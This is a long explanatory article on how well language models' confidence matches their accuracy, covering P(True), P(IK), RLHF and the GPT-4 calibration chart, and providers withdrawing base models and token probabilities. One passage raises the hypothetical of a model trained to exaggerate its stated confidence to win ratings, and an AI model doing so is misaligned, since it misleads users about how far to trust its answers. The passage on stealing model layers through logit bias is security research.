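Still, right answers tended to get a higher P(True) than wrong ones. When the researchers added 20 solved examples, calibration improved a lot, but AUROC improved much less. The examples mostly taught the model how to scale its confidence. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, 50 examples in the prompt were enough for GPT-3 to state calibrated percentages.

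In a variant of P(True), Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model would then judge whether "James Monroe" was correct. This clearly improved performance on tasks with short answers, but helped much less with mathematics solutions and programs. The list contains the same information as sampled confidence, but the model compares the answers itself instead of a researcher counting them.

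The researchers drew 200 answers to each question and measured how varied they were, expecting little variety when the model knew the answer. This worked less well on HumanEval's programming problems as the models grew, because larger models often write many different correct programs for the same problem.

P(True) was still useful, since answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this benefit grew with model size. The smaller models' calibration curves on the hardest tasks are less informative because these models got almost everything wrong and could look calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

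### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the chance, predicted before the model proposes any answer, that it will answer a question correctly. Pre-training does not produce this number, so Kadavath and colleagues had to train the models to predict it.

Anthropic's researchers sampled 30 answers from the model to each TriviaQA question and checked them. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The prediction with the lowest loss is two thirds, the model's actual success rate on that question. The researchers added a small extra output that reads the network's internal state at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. They also tried having the model write a percentage, but saw no major gains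 in early experiments.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models. The researchers then tested the trivia-trained predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions together. Neither had trained on GSM8K. These are the results for the largest model:

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
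|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest example of discrimination transferring to a new task without calibration. The trivia-trained predictor was better on arithmetic than on trivia at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. Neither discrimination nor calibration transferred to LAMBADA, where the trivia-trained predictor gave uniformly low scores to passages that the model could often complete. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always predicting 50%.

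The trivia-trained predictor was underconfident on most new tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, but the predictor became overconfident there. A user who applied P(IK) to a new kind of question would therefore not know in advance whether to adjust it up or down.

P(IK) responded sensibly to extra information, although the researchers had trained it on questions alone. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On GSM8K, hints toward the right solution raised P(IK), and longer hints generally raised it more. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it.

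### Self-knowledge or just difficulty

A predictor like this could do well without any information about the model itself, just by recognising obscure questions, which are hard for every model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pre-training data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

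Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model was about 6 percentage points more confident on the questions that only it got right, so P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model. In a second test, the researchers trained both models to predict B's success. Model B did this better (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both models scored 0.863 at predicting A's success.

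Anthropic released neither the models nor the code, so outside groups had to rebuild the experiment. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did so with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. The study trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal state after the model had read a trivia question. The results resemble Anthropic's. The probes transferred well to simple arithmetic, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.86, but their AUROCs on GSM8K were only 0.50 to 0.60. The probes output a score instead of a probability, so the study does not test calibration.

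Whether models have any special access to their own knowledge is still disputed. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 would answer it correctly. Llama 3's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5's were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama 3 answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would have scored about the same. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak test, though Xiao and colleagues also found no clear advantage for self-prediction in their other experiments.

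*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) may explain the conflicting results. It tested three models, and on about 80% of factual questions both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. A probe on one model could therefore predict the second model's success by predicting the first's. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, as Anthropic had done in 2022, a model's own internal state predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's did. There was no such advantage in mathematics. This agrees with the small effect in Anthropic's trivia experiment and suggests that P(IK) mostly measures how hard the question is.

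### A quick test after RLHF

The 2022 study was almost entirely about base models, but Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on RLHF-trained versions of the same models.

Anthropic's researchers used the procedure from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During the reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its starting point, but it was so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. The procedure also had no ordinary instruction-tuning stage, so nearly all the difference from the base model comes from preference training. This makes the comparison cleaner than most later ones.

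The RLHF models looked very badly calibrated. The researchers were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. But a single temperature adjustment, *T* = 2.5, largely fixed the models' calibration on three evaluations.

Suppose a base model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and is right on 60% of such questions. If training multiplies all its logits by 2.5, the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The model still gives the same option the highest probability and is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence is now 92%. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

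The experiment suggests that RLHF affected the probabilities on these tests roughly as if it had multiplied every logit by the same number, though real training doesn't do that. RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. If the model had instead become equally confident about everything, one temperature could still have lowered its average confidence to its average accuracy on one test, but the same temperature would not have worked on all three unless they happened to be about equally hard.

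Bai and colleagues had earlier found evidence of similar sharpening when they measured how strongly their models associated occupations with gender. The RLHF models behaved much like models without RLHF run at a temperature of about 0.6. That corresponds to multiplying the logits by about 1.7, less than the factor of 2.5 that the calibration test implies. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Bai and colleagues described their explanation as rough.

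The evidence for the repair is limited. Kadavath and colleagues showed it in a chart but did not give calibration errors before and after, and they tested only the probabilities of the answers. They did not check whether P(True) or P(IK) still worked after RLHF, and warned that some of their methods might work less well on RLHF models. Xiao and colleagues later tested P(True), without further training, on MMLU answers from two instruction-tuned models and measured an ECE of about 0.2. They had no base models for comparison, so this does not show how much of the error came from post-training.

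Kadavath and colleagues also cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Bai and colleagues had observed that a model's outputs become less varied as RLHF continues, so the right temperature presumably depends on how long the training lasts. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that, when asked to, could match its choice of "he" or "she" for an occupation to the real share of women in it. The model was well calibrated on this task after 50 steps of RLHF, but with more steps it tended to put all its probability on one pronoun.

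## The GPT-4 chart of March 2023

Eight months after Anthropic's quick test, OpenAI published a similar comparison for a model the public could use, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report warns in a short section on limitations that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and may not double-check its work. It then compares the model's calibration before and after post-training in two sentences and a pair of plots. OpenAI called the pre-trained model "highly calibrated" and wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

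### What the plots show

Both plots are reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU. For each question, OpenAI took the log probability the model gave each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these values into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. Each question contributes four entries, three of them wrong answers. The ECE printed on the plots is 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

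The ECE of 0.074 probably understates how overconfident the model was in the answers it chose. For an overconfident model, the ECE computed over all four options is roughly half the ECE computed over only the top answer. If OpenAI used all the plotted entries, which it does not specify, 0.074 corresponds to about 15 percentage points of overconfidence in the top answer.

GPT-4's accuracy on all of MMLU was 86.4%. A model with that accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.068 by the same method. The comparison is rough, because the 86.4% is for the pre-trained model with five solved questions in the prompt, and accuracy on the subset may have been lower. Still, it suggests that the post-trained model assigned close to 100% confidence to most of its answers.

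In the post-trained model's plot, the bins between 60% and 90% are much further from the diagonal than those between 10% and 40%. The sharpening that Anthropic had seen in its own RLHF models could produce this pattern. Suppose a calibrated model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. Multiplying its logits by 2.5 changes these to about 0.60, 0.29, 0.05 and 0.05. The top option now has a probability of 60% but is still correct only 40% of the time, while the second option's probability has barely changed. Other changes to the probabilities could produce a similar plot, so the plot is not enough to establish that sharpening was the cause.

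### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not report which subset of MMLU it used, how many questions the subset had, or how many entries were in each bin. The subset was probably not tiny, since with only 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would usually get an ECE above 0.007 by chance. The worst-calibrated bins may contain few entries.

The prompt is also unknown. OpenAI published the prompts it used for a separate set of school and professional exams, but those had the model write an explanation before choosing a letter. When Anthropic had an RLHF model reason before choosing, the probabilities of the letters were close to 0 or 1, so a calibration test with the exam prompts would have measured something different from the chart. OpenAI did not explain whether both versions of GPT-4 received the questions in the same format.

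The plots also don't show which training step changed the calibration, only the combined effect of all the training after pre-training. They are labeled "pre-train" and "ppo". PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF, so the second model had evidently been through reinforcement learning. But it had probably been through other training as well. In describing its safety work, OpenAI mentions additional supervised fine-tuning data, and an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Any of these could have changed the probabilities.

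OpenAI did not report trying to correct the probabilities with a single temperature, although Kadavath and colleagues had already shown that this largely worked on Anthropic's models. This may be the most important omission. The test would have shown whether post-training had only sharpened GPT-4's probabilities, which anyone with access to them could easily have undone, or had damaged them in some worse way.

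The plots also cover only multiple-choice answers. OpenAI published no calibration results for free-text answers or for confidence that GPT-4 stated in words. It did remark that RLHF can make its models hedge excessively, which a model can do in its prose even when it is overconfident in its choice of letter.

Outside researchers could not fill these gaps. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Researchers would have needed token probabilities from both versions of the model to repeat the test, but OpenAI offered the public only the post-trained version.

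### Exam scores and truthfulness

The loss of calibration did not come with a general loss of ability. OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of its exams, and their average scores were nearly identical. Individual exams moved in both directions:

| Exam | Questions | Base model (%) | RLHF model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
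| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of all exams tested | | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The largest swings are mostly noise. The 13-point drop in microeconomics, for example, is a difference of four questions. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially change the base model's capability.

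Post-training therefore seems to have worsened GPT-4's calibration without lowering its exam accuracy. However, the exams and the calibration test used different questions and probably different prompts, and OpenAI did not report either model's accuracy on the MMLU subset. Keeping the exam scores equal also took deliberate effort. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-4*, says that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers actively try to prevent this. OpenAI described no similar effort for calibration. The post attributes the loss of calibration to the company's "current" post-training process, so a different process might avoid it.

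On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. For example, the RLHF model no longer chose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, though it still answered "Presley" instead of "Perkins" when asked about a guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor. OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the post-training data, so some of the gain could come from memorization. Even so, GPT-4's worse calibration on MMLU clearly did not make it less truthful across the board.

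### How readers understood it

Readers noticed the calibration result immediately. In *GPT-4*, a discussion of the release on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the result weird and concerning. Another replied that it was not new, since people had already noticed that fine-tuning makes a model's outputs less varied, an effect known as mode collapse. A third considered it a bad sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, arguing that a reasonably safe method should preserve or improve calibration.

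One reply argued that the result was roughly what anyone should expect. If a model puts the chance that the answer is A at 80% and the chance that it is B at 20%, a user wants it to answer A every time, not four times out of five. A little arithmetic supports this. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers A with probability *s*. Its expected reward is

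$$0.8s + 0.2(1 - s) = 0.2 + 0.6s,$$

which is highest when *s* is 1. Reinforcement learning with this reward pushes the probability of "A" toward 100%, even though the evidence for A has not changed.

On this view, the probability that an assistant gives to a letter is its tendency to choose that letter, which is no longer the same as its confidence that the letter is correct. The chart would then show that token probabilities had become a poor measure of GPT-4's confidence, but not that the model had become worse at judging what it knew. This is a good argument, but the loss of calibration still matters, because anyone who had relied on token probabilities to decide which answers to check would need a replacement. The same commenter thought that asking the model for an explicit estimate would probably work less well than reading the base model's probabilities.

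"Calibration" in the chart refers to token probabilities, as the caption confirms. Some readers misunderstood the test. One assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how confident it was, and that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate to win higher ratings. That would have been a more troubling finding, since the model would have been misleading people about its confidence. Another commenter pointed out that "calibration" in such a report almost always refers to token probabilities.

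The base model's good calibration was itself a puzzle, because a base model learns to predict text written by people, and people are often badly calibrated. The question came up in November 2023 in the comments on dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), a blog post that had tested GPT-4's forecasts. At first dynomight found it intuitive that next-token training would produce calibrated predictions, but a commenter called Sune disagreed. Sune argued that if a model continued a story many times, it would make sense for the endings to occur about as often as they do in similar stories, but that when a model writes a percentage, there is no obvious reason for the number to be right unless the percentages in its training text were right too. Another commenter added that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model imitating them would do the same,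 which would limit its calibration. dynomight came to agree that the result was surprising.

These objections are strong for percentages that a model writes out, but OpenAI's chart measured the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters. When a text includes both an exam question and its answer, the letter after "Answer:" usually comes from an answer key, and most answer keys are right. The base model therefore has to predict the correct letter rather than imitate a typical person's confidence. If it cannot tell which letter is correct, it predicts better by dividing its probability among the plausible ones. Theoretical work from 2023 onward made this explanation more precise.

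One weakness of the explanation is that a model trained to predict text should also learn the mistakes that writers commonly repeat. On questions about popular misconceptions, a base model could predict the text well and be confidently wrong about the world. But Anthropic's largest base model had been well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it chose among lettered options, so the problem may be smaller than expected in that format.

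### How one chart became the standard citation

Early citations were cautious. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), posted two months after GPT-4's release, said the technical report had "raised the question" of whether RLHF harms calibration. By October, *SuperHF* (2023), which proposed an alternative to RLHF, cited the report as showing that RLHF can significantly hurt calibration.

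In the *SuperHF* experiments, RLHF did not always worsen calibration, which was measured by the mean squared error of calibration curves on MMLU. RLHF reduced the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when applied to LLaMA, a base model from Meta, but raised it from 0.0081 to 0.0102 when applied to an instruction-tuned model. The effect in these experiments depended on the model's earlier training, information that OpenAI's chart does not include.

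Later papers nevertheless stated the result in general terms. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the GPT-4 report and Kadavath and colleagues for the claim that RLHF can cause miscalibration by "collapsing" a model's output distribution. The test by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic supports that explanation, but OpenAI gave no explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two plots with a caption that describes them as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, although the original referred to post-training as a whole. It also states that "empirical studies" show base models are often calibrated, citing only this chart for the claim. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

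In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cited the GPT-4 report to support the claim that both instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. The chart shows only the base model and the final one, so it cannot support a separate claim about instruction tuning. The claim may still be right. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning caused most of the decline in calibration in the open models they tested, and that RLHF added little.

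The chart was easy to grasp and showed a large difference between two versions of one of the strongest models of its time, which helps explain its popularity. Anthropic's earlier experiment also supported the general claim, so OpenAI was never its only source. But both companies had tested their own unreleased base models on questions with lettered answer options, and citing the two results repeatedly did not add evidence about other models or other kinds of answer.

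## The withdrawal of base models and token probabilities, 2023–2026

OpenAI never made the GPT-4 base model generally available, so outsiders could not repeat its test of the model's calibration before and after post-training. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its older base models. OpenAI and Google stopped returning token probabilities for their strongest models. By late 2026, users of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer choose the sampling temperature.

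### OpenAI's last base models

In early 2023, outsiders could still have run a similar test on a fairly recent model. OpenAI had disclosed in late 2022 that code-davinci-002, which it offered for writing code, was the base model for text-davinci-002, and that text-davinci-003 had also gone through reinforcement learning. All three returned token probabilities, so a researcher could have measured calibration before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. That covers more stages than OpenAI's own chart shows for GPT-4.

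On 20 March 2023, six days after the GPT-4 report appeared, OpenAI announced that code-davinci-002 would close in three days. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept the model available through a program for approved researchers. OpenAI's history of API closures lists the model twice, the second time among the base models that closed on 4 January 2024.

The January 2024 closure removed the GPT-3 base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and the instruction-tuned models up to text-davinci-003. Models that customers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's original fine-tuning interface stopped working on the same day. These presumably included the GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned in 2022 to state its confidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the early GPT-3 studies on the original models.

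OpenAI offered two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, as replacements. It stopped new fine-tuning of both in October 2024, and in September 2025 it announced that it would shut them down in a year, citing declining usage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still listed 28 September as their shutdown date. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so they evidently shut down as planned. This time OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini as replacements, which are both assistants.

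OpenAI's list of model shutdowns goes back to 2022 and includes no GPT-4 base model. A few outside groups got access to one by arrangement, including Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who included it in their simulations of military and diplomatic decisions. But this access depends on OpenAI's approval, so other groups can't count on getting it to check a result.

OpenAI also shut down the original March 2023 version of the GPT-4 assistant on 26 March 2026 and set 23 October as the shutdown date for its June 2023 successor. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce even the post-trained half of the chart.

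### Token probabilities

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities to the public at first. OpenAI added them to its chat interface in December 2023 but did not offer them for its later reasoning models, which write a long, mostly hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models had lacked them since the first, o1-preview. The developer who started the thread had been using token probabilities to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, and could no longer do so after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

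In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an API error stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, but one of them still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI now tells developers, in *Using GPT-6*, to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI presents as the more capable models, do not.

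The older models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, which have no reasoning mode, will also shut down, on 14 January 2027. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to measure confidence when the right answer was missing from the options, so those measurements will also become impossible to repeat.

Google's support for token probabilities was patchy from the start. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported hitting a daily limit after three requests, and another found that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models rejected requests for token probabilities. The feature then worked for a while on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro through Vertex, Google's cloud service, until users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the same code had begun returning an error.

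Google deliberately removed token probabilities from its Gemini 3.X models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. J_Kvt was told that the change was intentional and applied to all 3.X models. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, got a similar reply about Google's newer programming interface, which also omits them.

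Anthropic has never offered token probabilities in its public API or sold access to a base model. The favourable results that Kadavath and colleagues reported in its 2022 study are therefore as hard to check now as they were then.

### What reasoning does to a token probability

Restoring token probabilities would not by itself make reasoning models easy to test. Suppose a model reads a question *q*, writes some reasoning *r* and then gives an answer *a*. Its overall probability of giving that answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

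$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

The token probability of the final letter measures only how likely that letter is given the reasoning the model happened to write. If the reasoning leads to B in 70% of runs and to C in the other 30%, and the model almost always follows its reasoning, the letter it gives will have a probability near 1 every time. A researcher who used that number as the model's confidence would record about 99% for B on some runs and about 99% for C on others, even though the model's overall chance of answering B is 70%.

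Anthropic had seen the same effect in 2022 when it used a model that reasoned before judging harmful responses. Losing token probabilities therefore matters less for letter-choice diagrams with a reasoning model than it would have with GPT-4. The loss matters more for P(True), because a researcher could let the model reason and answer, then ask in a separate request, with reasoning switched off, whether the answer is correct. This method requires token probabilities and a way to switch off reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra offers neither.

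### Sampling controls

A researcher without token probabilities can still estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but the result depends on the sampling temperature. If a model answers without reasoning first and assigns 0.7 to one option and 0.3 to another, it gives the first option 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% at 0.5, and about 60% at 2. A researcher who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether high agreement among the answers comes from the model's probabilities or from the sampling settings. In a reasoning model, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so no simple formula can correct for its effect.

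Anthropic restricted the temperature and top-p settings in 2026. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, dates the removal of the temperature setting to Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the permitted values for a model launched that June: temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset. Top-p discards the least likely tokens, so at 0.99 it removes at most the last 1% of the probability. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to omit the settings.

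A temperature of 1 is the best single setting for measuring sampled confidence because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But when the temperature is fixed, researchers cannot check whether a result holds at other temperatures or make an experiment more repeatable by setting it near 0.

Google's restrictions on temperature are harder to interpret. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that a temperature below 1.0 could make the model loop or perform worse, particularly on difficult mathematics and reasoning. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* later advised against changing the setting on any Gemini 3 model, explaining that Google had optimized the models' reasoning for the defaults. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, Google ignores the setting and plans to reject it in later generations. In its instructions for moving to Gemini 4, Google tells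 developers to remove it.

Google also describes Gemini 3 models as managing their own sampling, which could mean that the effective temperature can change with the question, or only that Google has fixed it at 1. If it can change, the same level of agreement among sampled answers may reflect different underlying probabilities on different questions. A fixed temperature would make sampled confidence as easy to interpret as it is for Anthropic's models.

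Some newer models also no longer let researchers begin the assistant's reply, a change that has drawn less notice. Researchers could start the reply with "The answer is (", for instance, so that the next token had to be a letter. Repeating this at temperature 1 gives a direct estimate of the letter probabilities, even when the provider withholds them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini models from 3.6 Flash on reject a reply that the user has begun. Claude Fable 5.2 also has no setting to turn off its reasoning.

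These changes make even simple measurements expensive. Reading the four letter probabilities for MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions takes one request per question. When the probabilities are unavailable, researchers can estimate them by sampling answers repeatedly. Sampling each question 100 times takes 1.4 million requests and gives a standard error of about 0.05 for a probability of 0.7. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, the output alone would cost about $28,000 at its price of $40 per million output tokens. A test on 1,000 questions would cost about $2,000, which a university group could afford but would not want to repeat for every prompt format.

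### What each kind of access allows

| Measurement | Access needed | What text alone allows |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of post-training on calibration | Base model and its assistant version | Nothing |
| Reliability diagram for lettered options | Token probabilities of the letters | An estimate from many samples |
| P(True) | Token probability of "True" | An estimate from many samples |
| Temperature scaling of answers | Logits or token probabilities | Rescaling of sampled or stated confidences only |
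| P(IK), trained as in 2022 | The model's internal state and weights | Nothing |
| Sampled confidence | Repeated answers at a known temperature | Repeated answers at the provider's setting |
| Stated confidence | Text | The full measurement |

The lack of a base model is the most serious of these limits, because sampling from an assistant cannot show how well calibrated the model was before post-training. The limits in the lower rows are why research on closed models after GPT-4 moved toward measuring confidence from what models state and from repeated samples.

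Researchers could also study calibration by fine-tuning models through an API. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers will then need an open model or another provider to run experiments like Lin and colleagues'.

### The case for withholding, and against it

OpenAI's published reasons for closing models are mostly about running a product. In its 2026 announcement, reproduced in *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum, OpenAI said the closures would improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Several developers found this unconvincing. One had spent a lot of time fine-tuning models that were closing, and another expected to move to Mistral, Chinese or open models. Keeping a little-used model available takes money and hardware, so OpenAI's reason is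 credible for davinci-002. But OpenAI could have released the weights of such an old model instead, which would have served researchers better than an API.

A stronger reason to withhold the base version of a leading model is that it has not learned to refuse requests, so it may continue a harmful document as readily as any other. The usual counterargument is that comparable open base models exist. This is plainly right for anything as old as GPT-3, but weaker for a model well ahead of the open ones. Supervised access for researchers would reduce the risk of sharing such a model.

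The best-documented concern about token probabilities is that they can be used to steal parts of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a mathematical symmetry, for less than $20. They used a setting that let users raise the scores (logits) of chosen tokens. By raising different tokens in turn and recording the resulting probabilities, they reconstructed the logits for the whole vocabulary. A model computes these logits from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so with enough examples they could work out the size of that set and the layer that converts it into logits. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

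Token probabilities also help a competitor train a copy, since a full distribution contains more information than a single sampled token. Withholding them makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, because a competitor can still train on text the model generates.

Neither concern requires a provider to withhold everything. A calibration test on MMLU needs four probabilities, rounded to two decimal places, for each question in a fixed public set. A provider could publish these for its base model and its assistant without offering an interface for requesting probabilities. It could also run the test itself and publish the chart, bins and prompts, as OpenAI partly did in 2023. The lack of such results from recent developers therefore reflects a choice about what to report as well as security concerns.

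### Open models with a published base

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read all its token probabilities, choose any temperature and write the opening words of its replies. But comparing the model's calibration before and after post-training also requires the base version, which some developers publish only for their smaller models.

Alibaba withheld some of the base models in its Qwen3 family, released in April 2025. Researchers often use Qwen3 because it covers many sizes with similar training. Alibaba published base versions of the standard models up to 14 billion parameters and of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It released only post-trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model and the largest model, which has 235 billion. A study of how the effect of post-training changes with size in Qwen3 therefore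 cannot include the best model or any other above 30 billion parameters.

OpenAI has not published base versions of its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. Researchers can again see the token probabilities of an OpenAI reasoning model, but without the base versions they cannot compare calibration before and after post-training, as the GPT-4 chart did.

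Some much larger Chinese models did come with a base model. DeepSeek released one for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) in December 2024, and Moonshot released one for Kimi K2 (about a trillion) in July 2025. Both are far more capable than the models in most open calibration studies. Running them takes a server with many high-end processors, which is probably why most of the evidence still comes from small models.

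### What "base" means now

Some base models outside the Olmo 3 family have also trained on assistant-style text. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had mixed instruction data into the pre-training of Qwen2, the predecessor of the Qwen2.5 models used in several calibration studies. Developers do this because it raises benchmark scores and gives post-training a better starting point. Developers who don't add such data will still collect some by accident, because web text from 2023 onward contains many chatbot conversations.

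Including instruction data in a base model's final training stage complicates the comparison with the assistant. Suppose that a model has an ECE of 0.02 after ordinary pre-training, 0.05 after a final stage that includes instruction data, and 0.10 after post-training. If the developer publishes only the last two versions, a researcher will attribute an increase of 0.05 to assistant training, although training on assistant-style text added 0.08 in total.

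The bias could also go the other way. In 2022, Meta's OPT could often identify the right answer to a multiple-choice question but not match it to its letter. A base model trained on exam-style instructions would handle the letters better and might therefore look better calibrated. That result would come partly from the kind of data people associate with assistants, so it would be weak evidence that plain text prediction produces calibration.

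One solution is to use models trained on text from before the problem arose. EleutherAI trained its 2023 Pythia models on a text collection assembled in 2020 and published 154 checkpoints for each model. However, the largest has only 12 billion parameters and scores close to chance on MMLU, so finding it well calibrated would be weak evidence about stronger models.

For newer models, the best option is a checkpoint saved before the developer added instruction data to training. Olmo 3 provides checkpoints from before and after the stage that added such data. In January 2026, the American developer Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. Alongside the usual base model, it released TrueBase, a checkpoint from after 10 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens. Arcee had not yet added instruction data or begun the final reduction of the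 learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

Comparing TrueBase with the ordinary base and the assistant would show how much calibration changes before post-training officially begins. It would not isolate the effect of the instruction data, because the ordinary base also had 7 trillion more tokens of training and a lower learning rate at the end. To isolate that effect, a developer would have to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the instruction data and one without, and keep everything else the same.

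## Stated and sampled confidence in closed models, 2023–2026

Researchers who could see only an assistant's text could test whether its stated confidence, or the agreement among its repeated answers, helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. They could not measure how post-training had changed its calibration. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers moved from testing models on trivia that the best ones mostly knew to testing them on exams designed to be too hard for them. Reported calibration errors rose from a few percent to nearly 90%, and much of that increase comes from the harder tests.

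### Asking for a probability

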